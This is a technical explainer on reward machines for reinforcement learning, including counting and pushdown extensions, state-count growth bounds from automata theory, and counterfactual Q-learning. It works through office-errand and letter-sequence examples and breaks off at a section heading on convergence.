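# Reward machines with counters and stacks: what they can express and how large the policies become

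## Rewards that depend on history, and reward machines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by giving it numerical rewards as it acts in an environment. By trying actions and observing the results, the agent gradually learns to prefer those that bring more reward over time. Someone has to write the rule that assigns the rewards, and this rule in effect defines the agent's task. In the standard theory, the reward for a step can depend only on where the agent was, what it did, and where it ended up. Many ordinary tasks don't fit this theory because whether a step deserves a reward depends on what happened earlier.

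A reward machine is a small automaton for giving rewards that depend on history. It reads events as they occur, moves among a finite number of internal states, and outputs a reward that depends on its current state. Researchers have since added counters or a stack for tasks that no finite number of states can handle, but a policy that reads this extra memory may need a table that grows with the length of the episode.

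### Fetching coffee

The usual example is an office errand. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) sets it on a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent observes its position and moves up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for visiting the coffee station and then the office, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent starts in cell (4, 6), with the coffee station one cell to the left and the office two cells below. If it steps left, steps back, and goes down twice, its last step, from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4), earns 1. If it goes straight down instead, its last step is the same but earns 0. The reward therefore can't be a function of the last step alone.

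The right action can also depend on history. On the successful route, the agent passes through (4, 6) twice and has to turn left on one visit and go down on the other. A rule based only on position must choose the same action both times, or at best choose at random with the same probabilities. Gaon and Brafman, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give a variant in which bringing coffee earns a reward only if someone asked for it earlier and nobody has served it yet. A reward is Markovian if the latest step determines it, and non-Markovian if it also depends on earlier history.

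### Decision processes and policy tables

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment. It consists of a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a transition function *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. An episode runs from a starting state until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit of *n* steps.

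Discounting gives a reward that arrives *k* steps from now a weight of γ^*k*, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the coffee reward, which comes on the fourth step, is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 at the start. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected discounted total.

Q-learning is a simple method for finding one. It keeps an estimate *q*(*s*, *a*) of the discounted total that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards what the step has just revealed:

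*q*(*s*, *a*) ← *q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in *s′*, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If the step ends the episode, the term with the maximum drops out. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate becomes optimal in the limit. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn from steps that another policy chose.

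A policy stored this way is a table with one row for each state it can distinguish. The office grid needs 12 × 9 = 108 rows. The number of rows is a fair measure of how hard the policy is to learn, because the agent must gather experience for each one.

### From events to rewards

An obvious remedy for a history-dependent reward is to add state variables that track whatever part of the past bears on the reward, so that existing methods apply again. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) described this approach in *Rewarding Behaviors* and noted that finding good variables takes considerable cleverness, especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small.

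Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a standard form for the added memory. They reasoned that people program reward functions, so there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the agent, which could use it to learn faster.

The construction has two parts, a labelling function and a machine. The labelling function *L* takes an environment step (*s*, *a*, *s′*) and returns the event that the machine reads. An event is the set of propositions that hold at that step, drawn from a finite list such as coffee, mail, office and decoration. On most steps in the office example, the set is empty.

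The reward machine consists of a finite set *U* of states, an initial state *u*₀, a set *F* of terminal states, and two functions. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and the event, and returns the next machine state. In this simple version, the reward function δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment that appeared in a journal in 2022, gives a more general definition in which each machine state outputs a whole reward function over environment steps. This function can, for instance, penalize a robot slightly for the force it applies at every step.

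Three machine states are enough for the coffee errand: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done". The event coffee moves the machine from "no coffee" to "has coffee". The event office moves it from "has coffee" to "done" and gives a reward of 1. In every other case, the state stays the same and the reward is 0.

| Move | Event | State before | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | coffee | no coffee | has coffee | 0 |
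| right | none | has coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| down | none | has coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| down | office | has coffee | done | 1 |

On the direct route, the machine reads no event and then office, stays in "no coffee", and gives no reward. The two visits to (4, 6) now also differ, because the machine is in "no coffee" on one and "has coffee" on the other.

Reward machines can express prohibitions in the same way. Toro Icarte and colleagues put fragile decorations in the office, and stepping on one sends the machine to a terminal state without reward. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) encodes a right-of-way rule for a car, which must stop for exactly one time unit at an intersection on an ordinary road and must not stop on a priority road. The machine has separate states for driving on a priority road, driving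 on an ordinary road, and having stopped there. Any violation leads to a state from which no reward is possible.

All of this depends on the labelling function. If it misses the coffee, the machine is in the wrong state from then on. Parac and colleagues point out that real detectors are noisy, and their method keeps a probability distribution over machine states instead of a single state. It did about as well as baselines with handcrafted machines. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) makes the more basic objection that without a suitable labelling function, a reward machine cannot represent even a Markovian task. This is true of simple reward machines, because if two steps have the same label, a machine in a given state must give both the same reward. But under the general definition, a single machine state can express any Markovian reward, because the reward function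 it outputs takes the environment step itself as input.

### The product process

The agent's choice should depend on both its position and the machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues formalize this with a Markov decision process called the product process, whose states are pairs (*s*, *u*) of an environment state and a machine state. From (*s*, *u*), action *a* leads to (*s′*, *u′*) with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) if *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and with probability 0 for any other *u′*. Once the machine reaches a terminal state, it stays there. The machine is deterministic, so all the randomness in the process comes from the environment.

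The reward is Markovian again in the product process. A policy earns the same expected discounted return there as in the original environment with the machine attached, so Q-learning works unchanged on a table *q*(*s*, *u*, *a*). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one.

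The number of rows in the table is the number of grid cells times the number of machine states, so 100 cells and 3 states give 300 rows. (The 100 rows for "done" are never used, because the episode is over by then, but the usual definition includes them.) The blow-up, the factor by which the machine's memory multiplies the rows, is 3. It doesn't depend on the episode length *n*, so the table has 300 rows whether the limit is 20 steps or 20,000.

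With four actions, a policy that keeps a full record of the agent's moves has to distinguish 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences after ten moves, and each further move multiplies that number by four. The reward machine sorts all of these sequences into three classes. Given the position and the class, nothing else about the past affects future rewards.

### Counterfactual updates

A designer who writes down a reward machine also gives the agent a way to learn faster, because the agent can use each real step to make one update for every machine state. Suppose the agent moves from *s* to *s′* by action *a*. The labelling function returns the event for that step, and the agent knows δᵤ and δᵣ, so it can compute what the machine would have done from any of its states. For each machine state *ū*, the agent computes the next state δᵤ(*ū*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)) and the matching reward, then updates *q*(*s*,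 *ū*, *a*) as if the machine had been in *ū*.

When the agent walks straight to the office without coffee, plain Q-learning on the product process updates only the row for (4, 5) and "no coffee", where going down earned nothing. A counterfactual update also changes the row for (4, 5) and "has coffee", where the same step would have earned 1. If the estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the entry for going down in that row rises to 0.5 after this one update, so the agent has some guidance on what to do with coffee before it has ever carried any.

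These invented experiences are valid because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the machine state, so the step from *s* to *s′* would have had the same probability in any machine state. The convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies directly. The learning method must be off-policy, since the agent learns about machine states in which it might have acted differently. The 2018 paper kept a separate table for each machine state, and the later one merged them into a single table, but the two versions make identical updates when tables are used.

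Toro Icarte and colleagues first tested the method on four errands in the office grid, over 60 independent runs. Q-learning with counterfactual updates quickly solved all four optimally and did far better than plain Q-learning on the product process. The gap was much wider in a larger crafting world with ten tasks, where rewards are rarer. They also used neural networks instead of tables to train a simulated running robot to shuttle between two points. With counterfactual updates, the robot completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without them, the same learning algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps.

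Counterfactual updates help less when an agent working on one stage of a task never makes accidental progress on another. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed such a task. A robot had to run to a distant point, passing markers that advanced the reward machine through a chain of six states, and received the large reward only at the end. The updates helped in some runs, but not reliably.

They also add computing time, because each real step now triggers one update for each of the machine's states. On the hardest office errand, the average run time rose from 2.5 seconds to 11.9. When the agent learned all ten crafting tasks together, it updated every state of every task's machine, and the average rose from 1.3 minutes to 49.2. The extra time is tolerable when the machine has a handful of states, but may not be when the machine's memory can take thousands of values.

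### Regular languages

To say exactly which rewards a reward machine can express, it helps to write each event as a letter, so that an episode becomes a string. A language, in the technical sense, is a set of strings. It is regular if some finite automaton can recognise it, that is, read any string letter by letter and finish in an accepting state exactly when the string belongs to the set. Regular expressions, which build patterns out of letters by sequence, choice and repetition, describe the same sets. With *c* for coffee, *o* for office and *x* for no event, the completed coffee errands are the strings that match

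(*x* or *o*)\* *c* (*x* or *c*)\* *o*

where the star means "any number of times, including none". The part before the first *c* corresponds to the machine state "no coffee", and the part after it to "has coffee".

A reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the reward depends only on which of a finite set of regular expressions the history matches. That covers sequences, loops, conditions, subtasks in any order, and safety constraints. Programs can translate several formal languages, including some versions of temporal logic (a notation for statements about what happens "eventually" or "always"), into reward machines, so a designer need not draw the automaton by hand. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from task descriptions in plain language instead.

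Rewards that depend on an unbounded count of past events fall outside this class. Toro Icarte and colleagues noted this limit in 2018 and said that expressing such rewards would require an external memory, which they left for future work.

Two later papers extend the reward machine. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters, and shows that an ordinary reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack. Both designs keep the labelling function and the product process, but the *u* in each pair (*s*, *u*) is now a configuration, which consists of the machine state and the counter values or stack contents. The number of configurations that can arise may depend on how long the episode lasts.

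## When a finite reward machine is not enough

Automata theory has an exact test, found by Myhill and Nerode in the late 1950s, for whether a reward needs a counter or a stack. The test compares histories. A history is the string of events the machine has read so far.

### Distinguishable histories

Two histories are distinguishable if some continuation yields different rewards after one than after the other. In the coffee errand, the histories *x* (nothing has happened) and *c* (the agent has picked up coffee) are distinguishable because the continuation *o*, a visit to the office, yields 0 after *x* and 1 after *c*. The histories *c* and *xcx* are not distinguishable, because every continuation yields the same rewards after both. Two histories belong to the same class if they are not distinguishable. A finite reward machine can express the reward exactly when the number of classes is finite.

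To prove this, suppose a machine is in the same state after two histories *g* and *h*. From then on, the same events take it through the same states and produce the same rewards, so no continuation separates *g* from *h*. Distinguishable histories must therefore lead to different states, and infinitely many classes require infinitely many states.

Conversely, the classes can serve as the machine's states. If *g* and *h* are in the same class, any event earns the same reward after either one and leads both to the same next class, so the transitions and rewards are well defined. This machine is also the smallest possible. *The genus of regular languages* (2013) states this result for automata that recognise languages. The coffee errand has three classes, so its machine has three states.

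### Rewards that only look like counting

Many tasks that involve numbers pass the test. Suppose that ringing a bell earns 1 if the agent has visited a place A at least three times. Visits after the third change nothing, so there are four classes: no visits, one, two, and three or more. If the reward instead requires an even number of visits, there are only two classes, although the count can grow without limit.

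*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a task with a threshold *M* that the designer chooses in advance. The agent sees the letter A some number *N* of times and then the letter B. It must then go to C if *N* is less than *M*, and to D otherwise. A reward machine needs a separate state for each count below *M*, but one state covers every count from *M* upwards, because the right behaviour no longer changes. For *M* = 500 the machine is tedious to write, but it doesn't grow with the length of the episode.

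A finite reward machine is enough if the environment limits how high the counts can go, just as it is if the rule sets a threshold. Bester and colleagues give "collect and deliver exactly one coffee" for each person in the office as a task that no reward machine can express, but this is true only if the number of people has no upper limit. In an office of at most ten people, the counts stop at ten, so a finite machine can express the task.

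### Rewards with infinitely many classes

In the letter task of Bester and colleagues, the agent has to see A *N* times, then B once, then C exactly *N* times, where *N* can be any positive whole number, with no upper limit. After two As, the continuation "B, C, C" completes the task and earns 1. After five As, the same continuation earns 0 because three Cs are still missing. The same argument separates any two different numbers of As, so each number has its own class and no finite machine can express the reward. A rule that asks only for as many Cs as As, in any order, fails the test in the same way, so the order of the letters is not the cause of the difficulty.

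A count can also go up and down during the task. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent on a grid that must reach a target without draining its battery. Each unit of time at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each action uses one. Suppose one history leaves the agent with three units and another leaves it with eight, and that five more moves reach the target. With three units the agent runs out of charge on the way, and with eight it arrives with three left. Any two levels of charge can be separated this way, so each level is its own class.

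This example assumes that the battery has no maximum charge, since a finite machine could track the levels from 0 to *K* if the capacity were *K* units. It also assumes that the environment state does not include the charge, since otherwise the reward machine would not need to track it.

The third kind of task requires more than a number. In the maze of Varricchione and colleagues, the agent has to find a treasure and then return to the exit by the same path in reverse. They define the successful strings with a grammar, in which *P* stands for a round trip:

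*P* → up *P* down | down *P* up | left *P* right | right *P* left | treasure

A round trip is either the treasure alone, or a move followed by a shorter round trip and then the opposite move. The task is a round trip followed by the exit. One successful string is "up, up, left, treasure, right, down, down, exit".

Any two different paths to the treasure are distinguishable, because the moves that retrace the first path earn the reward after that path but not after the other. Each path therefore forms its own class. Knowing the number of moves, or even the number of each kind, is not enough, because the order matters too.

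### What a limit on episode length changes

Most reinforcement-learning experiments stop each episode after at most *n* steps. A finite machine can then express every one of these rewards, because there are only finitely many event strings of length *n* or less, and a designer could in principle give each string its own state. With four possible events per step and a limit of 20 steps, this would take more than a trillion states. A good machine merges most of them, so the useful question is how small the machine can be and how fast it has to grow with *n*.

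Computer scientists call this quantity automaticity. Shallit's *Automaticity and Rationality* (2000) defines it as the number of states in the smallest automaton that gives the right answer on every string of length at most *n*. The test for distinguishable histories still applies, except that a continuation counts only if adding it to either history gives a string of length at most *n*. Glaister and Shallit's *Automaticity III* uses a lemma by Kaneps and Freivalds, which shows that the smallest automaton has exactly as many states as the largest set of histories in which every pair is distinguishable within *n* steps.

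For strings with equal numbers of two letters, Shallit shows that the automaton needs exactly *n* + 1 states. When *n* is even, this is because the automaton tracks the lead of A over C and can treat any lead above *n*/2 as *n*/2. Such a lead took more than *n*/2 steps to build up, so too few steps remain to cancel it. This leaves the *n* + 1 leads from −*n*/2 to *n*/2. Similarly, once the battery holds more charge than the agent can use before the episode ends, any extra charge makes no difference, so only about *n*/2 levels matter.

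The maze requires far more states. An outward path can last about half the episode, because the agent needs the other half to return. For *n* = 20, there are about a million sequences of ten moves, and each one that leads to the treasure needs its own state. For *n* = 40, there are over a trillion sequences of twenty moves.

Palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, lead to the same count. Shallit's results imply that an automaton for palindromes over *k* letters needs at least (*k*^(*n*/2 + 1) − 1)/(*k* − 1) states when *n* is even. For four letters and *n* = 20, this is 1,398,101, the number of strings of up to ten letters. Walls and the fixed position of the treasure rule out many paths in a real maze, but the number still grows exponentially as long as the agent continues to have a choice of moves.

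| Reward depends on | What the machine tracks | Growth with episode length *n* |
|---|---|---|
| coffee before office | whether the agent has coffee | constant (3 states) |
| at least three visits to A | visits, up to three | constant (4 states) |
| an even number of visits to A | odd or even | constant (2 states) |
| as many Cs as As | the lead of A over C | order *n* |
| a battery that never runs empty | the charge | order *n* |
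| returning by the same path | the whole path | exponential |

At these growth rates, a program can easily write out the 201 states for equal counts with a limit of 200 steps, but no computer could store a machine for retracing paths of a hundred moves.

### The slowest possible growth

If a reward fails the test, the finite machine needed for strings of length up to *n* cannot grow as slowly as the logarithm or the square root of *n*. Karp proved this in 1967, in *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines*. His result applies to any function from input strings to output symbols that no finite machine can compute. For infinitely many *n*, a machine that is right on all strings of length up to *n* must have more than *n*/2 + 1 states. Since the number of states is a whole number, this is equivalent to Shallit's version of the bound, at least (*n* +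 3)/2 states. The result covers reward machines because they also turn input strings into outputs.

One proof starts from an older result by Moore. If two automata with *p* and *q* states give the same output on every string of up to *p* + *q* − 2 letters, they give the same output on all strings.

Suppose no finite machine can express a reward, and let *a*(*n*) be the size of the smallest machine that is correct on all sequences of length at most *n*. Then *a*(*n*) has no upper limit, so it rises infinitely often. There are only finitely many machines of each size, so if one size were always enough, a single machine of that size would be correct at every length, which contradicts the assumption.

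Suppose *a* rises between *n* − 1 and *n*. The smaller and larger machines are both right on all strings up to length *n* − 1, so they agree on those strings, but on some string of length *n* only the larger machine is right. By Moore's result, *n* − 1 must be less than *a*(*n* − 1) + *a*(*n*) − 2. Since *a*(*n* − 1) is at most *a*(*n*) − 1, *a*(*n*) is at least (*n* + 3)/2. If the output depends on the latest event as well as the state, as in a simple reward machine, the same argument gives a lower bound of (*n* + 2)/2.

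So a reward's machine either stops growing or grows at least in proportion to *n*. Even a reward just outside the regular class needs a machine as large as counting requires. Shallit adds that this lower bound is the best possible in general.

The bound holds for infinitely many episode lengths, but not necessarily for all of them. For example, a reward could give a bonus on the 10th visit to A, the 1,000th, the 100,000th, and so on, multiplying by a hundred each time. No finite machine can express this reward for unlimited episodes. But if episodes are limited to 99,999 visits, a machine with about a thousand states is enough, because it can stop counting after the second bonus. The bound for that length would be about 50,000 states. With a limit of 100,000 visits, the machine needs more states than the bound.

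Karp's theorem also assumes that every string of events is possible. If A and C are ten steps apart and the agent has to alternate between them, it can make only about a hundred visits in a 1,000-step episode, so a much smaller machine is enough.

A single machine with counters or a stack can handle episodes of every length. The configurations it can reach within *n* steps act as the states of a finite machine for episodes of up to *n* steps, so there must be at least as many of them as the smallest such machine has states. There may be many more. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (2019) gives an example in which a string *w* is followed by a marker and then a repeat of the first log |*w*| letters of *w*. If the length is limited to *n*, only about the first log *n* letters can matter, and the smallest finite machine has on the order of *n* states. But an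 automaton that works for every length must be in a different state after every different string, because a long enough continuation can bring any letter into the part that must be repeated. The number of states it can reach within *n* steps therefore grows exponentially with *n*.

### Growth in the office task

Bester and colleagues compared finite and counting machines on a harder version of the office errand. The agent first collects all the mail, and the amount varies randomly between episodes. It then makes one coffee for each person who has mail and delivers everything. It fails immediately if it breaks a decoration or collects or delivers the wrong number of coffees.

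Their counting version has three non-terminal states, one for each stage of the errand, and two counters, for the mail and the coffees. It stays the same size however much mail there is. A finite reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counter values, so it kept growing as the researchers raised the maximum amount of mail.

The number of states a finite reward machine needs for this kind of errand grows quadratically with the maximum number of mail items, *m*. This count assumes one item of mail per person and treats each item of mail, each coffee and each delivery as one event. Before the first coffee, the machine needs *m* + 1 states, one for each possible amount of mail. While the agent is making coffee, it needs another *m*(*m* − 1)/2, one for each combination of mail and coffees so far. After the last coffee, only the number of remaining deliveries matters,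 which adds *m* more. The total is (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 non-terminal states, or 66 for ten items and 5,151 for a hundred. Glaister and Shallit prove that growth is at least quadratic for strings with the same pattern, a run of 0s followed by equally long runs of 1s and 2s.

Bester and colleagues also give a general method for converting a counting machine into a finite one when episode length is limited. No counter can exceed *b*, the episode length multiplied by the largest amount that a counter can rise in one step. A machine with *k* counters therefore becomes a finite machine with (*b* + 1)^*k* states for each original state. For example, two counters that rise by at most one per step, in episodes of 100 steps, give 101² = 10,201 states for each original state. The task usually needs fewer, because many combinations of counter values never occur or don't need to be distinguished.

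They needed complex programs to generate the finite machines for their comparison, and they warn that machines of this size are hard to check for mistakes. This is a serious drawback because a mistake in a reward machine changes the task the agent learns.

However, the size of the finite machine does not in itself slow learning. Bester and colleagues prove that the states of the converted machine correspond one to one with the configurations of the counting machine, so counterfactual updates provide the same information in both, and the agent needs the same number of environment steps to learn. Counters make the machine much shorter to write but do not reduce the number of cases the agent has to learn about.

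## Reward machines with counters

A counting reward automaton keeps the parts of a reward machine and adds *k* counters, each holding a whole number that starts at zero. Because the counters store the count, the automaton needs only a few states to track a count of any size. Bester and colleagues took the design from the counter machines that automata theorists have studied since the 1960s.

### States, zero-tests and counter changes

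Like an ordinary reward machine, a reward machine with counters has finite sets *U* of non-terminal states and *F* of terminal states, an initial state *u*₀, and one event σ for each environment step. Its next move depends on the current state, the event and a zero-test of each counter. The zero-test *Z* returns 0 if the counter is at zero and 1 otherwise, so counts of 1 and 1,000 give the same result.

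Two functions define the move. If **c** is the list of counter values, then

δ(*u*, σ, *Z*(**c**)) = (*u′*, **m**), with new counter values **c** + **m**

λ(*u*, σ, *Z*(**c**)) = the reward output

Here **m** is a list of integers, one per counter. The zero-tests on *k* counters have 2^*k* possible results, and the designer has to say what happens for each combination of state, event and result.

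No counter may fall below zero. If a transition subtracts one, the designer can guarantee this by allowing the transition only when the zero-test returns 1. This check is not enough for a transition that subtracts two, because the counter might be at 1. The machine would have to subtract one, test again, and subtract the other on a silent move (a transition that reads no event), which the definition allows.

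A configuration of this machine is a pair (*u*, **c**), where *u* is the machine's state and **c** is the vector of counter values. The machine's rules can test only whether a counter is zero, but the policy receives the actual counter values.

### Numbers or reward functions as output

In the general version of the machine, λ returns a reward function, which takes the environment step (*s*, *a*, *s′*) and gives the reward. In a simpler version, which Bester and colleagues call a constant counting reward automaton, λ returns a number. A designer can turn any constant machine into a general one by replacing each number *x* with a function that returns *x* for every step. The reverse is not always possible with the same events, because a reward function can give different rewards to two steps with the same label.

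A control task from Tristan Bester's 2024 master's thesis uses both versions. The agent steers a puck that has to stay close to three moving targets in turn, for *N* time steps each, while an enemy chases it. Three counters hold the time remaining for each target. In the version with numbers, the machine outputs a reward of 1 when the agent finishes with the third target and 0 otherwise. In the version with functions, the reward while the agent follows a target depends on its distance from that target. The agent also receives −10 for failing and 100 for completing the task. Distance varies continuously, so a finite list of events could not convey it to a machine that outputs only numbers.

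### Counting As and Cs

In the letter task, the agent must see A *N* times, then B, then C *N* times. One cell on the grid shows A until the agent has observed it *N* times, and B from then on. Bester and colleagues use a reward machine with two non-terminal states and one counter. In the table below, the machine counts As in the "counting" state and counts down the Cs in the "matching" state.

| State | Event | Counter | Change | Next state | Reward |
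|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| counting | A | any value | +1 | counting | 0 |
| counting | B | not zero | none | matching | 0 |
| counting | neither A nor B | any value | none | counting | 0 |
| matching | C | not zero | −1 | matching | 0 |
| matching | B | not zero | none | matching | 0 |
| matching | any event | zero | none | done | 1 |

Their diagram leaves out three cases. B can't occur in "counting" while the counter is at zero, because the agent always finds at least one A first. A can't occur in "matching", because the shared cell shows B by then. Empty events are common in "matching" while the counter is non-zero, because the agent has to walk between letters. The machine should stay as it is when they occur.

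For the sequence AABCC, the machine runs as follows.

| Step | Event | State after | Counter after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | counting | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | counting | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | matching | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | C | matching | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | C | matching | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | any event | done | 0 | 1 |

The reward comes one step after the last C because the machine tests the counter for zero before the move. At step 5 the counter is still at 1 when the machine tests it. If the episode stops after five steps, the agent completes the task but receives no reward.

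A silent move right after step 5 would give the reward on time, but the product process that Bester and colleagues define makes exactly one machine transition per environment step. The machine can instead leave the first A uncounted. It then needs a third state, for "no A yet", and its counter holds *N* − 1 when the agent reaches B. The counter is already zero when the agent reaches the last C, so the machine can give the reward immediately.

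If the fifth event is a second B instead of a C, the run fails to earn the reward.

| Step | Event | State after | Counter after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | counting | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | counting | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | matching | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | C | matching | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | B | matching | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | none | matching | 1 | 0 |

Under the written rule, AABCB has failed permanently, because the agent cannot remove the extra B. But the machine ignores that B, and one more C followed by any event would still earn the reward. It also ignores a C that comes before B, so it rewards ACBC. The machine therefore rewards sequences outside the language it is meant to express. A designer who wants to enforce the exact order has to send both kinds of mistake to a terminal state without reward.

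### Why the office errand needs two counters

In the harder office errand, the agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee per item, and delivers everything. Bester and colleagues draw the machine with the states "fetch mail", "make coffee" and "deliver". Each state has a transition to a terminal state, taken if the agent breaks a decoration or gets a number wrong. The simplified drawing doesn't show the counter changes.

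The machine can test a counter for zero but can't compare two counters directly, so one option is to move the count from one counter to the other. Each item of mail adds one to the mail counter. Each coffee then takes one from the mail counter and adds one to the coffee counter. When the mail counter reaches zero, the agent has made the right number of coffees, and the coffee counter holds the number of deliveries. The labelling function has to indicate when the mail room is empty, because the mail counter counts only the items the agent has taken so far.

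With two items of mail, and leaving out the steps on which nothing happens, a successful run looks like this:

| Event | State after | Mail counter | Coffee counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail | fetch mail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| mail, room empty | make coffee | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | make coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | make coffee | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| delivery | deliver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| delivery | deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
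| none | done | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine would end the task without reward if the agent got a third coffee, since the mail counter would already be at zero, or if the agent made a delivery while that counter was above zero.

With a single counter, the machine could count down from the amount of mail as the agent makes coffee and reach zero at the right moment, but it would then have no record of how many deliveries to make. If it didn't change the counter during this stage, it couldn't check the number of coffees.

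No other way of using one counter avoids this problem. While the agent is making coffee, the machine must track both the amount of mail and the number of coffees made. With up to 100 items of mail, there are 4,950 such pairs in which the agent has made at least one coffee and has at least one left to make. Any two of these pairs are distinguishable because they differ in how many coffees are still to be made or in how many deliveries must follow. The agent can reach each pair within 199 events. In that time, a three-state machine whose single counter rises by at most one per event can reach only 3 × 200 = 600 configurations, so some distinguishable histories must share a configuration. Adding states only raises the amount of mail at which this happens, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the amount of mail, while the number of configurations grows only in proportion to it.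 Two counters are enough for this task and, in principle, for any computation, as Varricchione and colleagues point out.

### Ordinary reward machines as a special case

An ordinary reward machine is a counting reward automaton in which every transition adds zero to every counter. The counters start at zero and stay there, so the zero-tests always return 0 and only the transitions for that result ever apply. If δᵤ and δᵣ are the transition and reward functions of a simple reward machine, the matching counting machine has

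δ(*u*, σ, **0**) = (δᵤ(*u*, σ), **0**) and λ(*u*, σ, **0**) = δᵣ(*u*, σ)

The coffee machine, for example, keeps its three states and all its transitions.

When episodes have a fixed maximum length, a designer can also replace a counting machine with a finite one. Apart from its size, the finite machine is harder to write because its states no longer separate the stage of the task from the count. Bester's thesis gives the example of moving from one stage to the next while the counter stays at zero. The counting machine's configurations show both the stage and the count, but the finite machine replaces them with numbered states that show neither.

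### The product process with counters

Each state of the product process is now a triple (*s*, *u*, **c**) of an environment state, a machine state and a list of counter values. Otherwise the construction is the same as for an ordinary reward machine, so Q-learning still applies.

The counters have no upper limit, so in general the process has infinitely many states. Bester and colleagues make it finite by limiting the episode to *n* steps. If no transition adds more than *d* to a counter, no counter can exceed *b* = *n* × *d*, and each can take *b* + 1 values. (The definition in their paper lets the values run from 1 to *b*, which must be a slip, because the counters start at zero.)

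For the letter machine on a grid of 100 cells, with *n* = 50 and *d* = 1, the policy table has 100 × 2 × 51 = 10,200 rows, not counting those for "done". Varricchione and colleagues warn that such growth can slow learning severely. The agent never uses many of these rows. It has to leave the A cell and come back to observe another A, so it can see at most 25 As in 50 steps.

### Counterfactual Q-learning

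Bester and colleagues adapted counterfactual updates to counters in an algorithm they call Counterfactual Q-Learning. It goes as follows:

1. Set every estimate *q*(*s*, *u*, **c**, *a*) to 0.
2. At the start of each episode, put the machine in *u*₀, the counters at zero and the environment in a starting state.
3. Choose an action for the current triple (*s*, *u*, **c**), usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
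4. Take the action, observe *s′*, and compute the event *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*).
5. For every non-terminal machine state *ū* and every list of counter values **c̄**, compute the reward *r* and the next configuration (*û*, **ĉ**) that this event would have produced.
6. If *û* is terminal or *s′* ends the episode, move *q*(*s*, *ū*, **c̄**, *a*) towards *r*. Otherwise, move it towards *r* + γ max *q*(*s′*, *û*, **ĉ**, *a′*).
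7. Update the machine's real configuration with the same event, replace *s* with *s′*, and go back to line 3 unless the episode is over.

Lines 5 and 6 replace the single update of plain Q-learning. For finite reward machines, Toro Icarte and colleagues needed only two extra lines of code, and counters add one more loop. The loops include the real configuration, so it needs no separate update.

For this reason, the loop over counter values has to start at 0. In the published pseudocode it starts at 1, so an agent that followed it would never update the rows in which every episode begins. The 2023 pseudocode also leaves out the step that replaces *s* with *s′*, which the thesis restores. If a counter is already at *b*, an event that adds to it leads to a row that doesn't exist, so a program has to skip that update or cap the counter.

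Suppose the agent in the letter task is on the C cell and hasn't observed any As. It steps off the cell. In the configuration "matching" with the counter at 0, any event would have earned 1, so with α = 0.5 the estimate for this step rises from 0 to 0.5. The agent then steps back onto C. If the counter had been at 1, this step would have lowered it to 0, where the best estimate is now 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.45, and the estimate rises to 0.225. Each further round trip extends the estimates to the next higher count. The agent can therefore learn how to finish the task when several Cs remain, even before it has observed an A.

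Each real step triggers |*U*| × (*b* + 1)^*k* updates, where |*U*| is the number of non-terminal states, compared with one update in plain Q-learning. For the letter machine with a limit of 50 steps, there are 2 × 51 = 102 updates. For the office machine with a limit of 100 steps, there are 3 × 101² = 30,603.

Most of those updates concern counter values that never occur. Bester and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a list of the values observed so far and looping only over those. The thesis experiments have at most three items of mail, so with the counter changes described above, only ten pairs of values can occur in successful runs. The algorithm makes at most 30 updates per step for these pairs. However, the agent learns nothing about counts it has not yet reached.

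### Conditions for convergence

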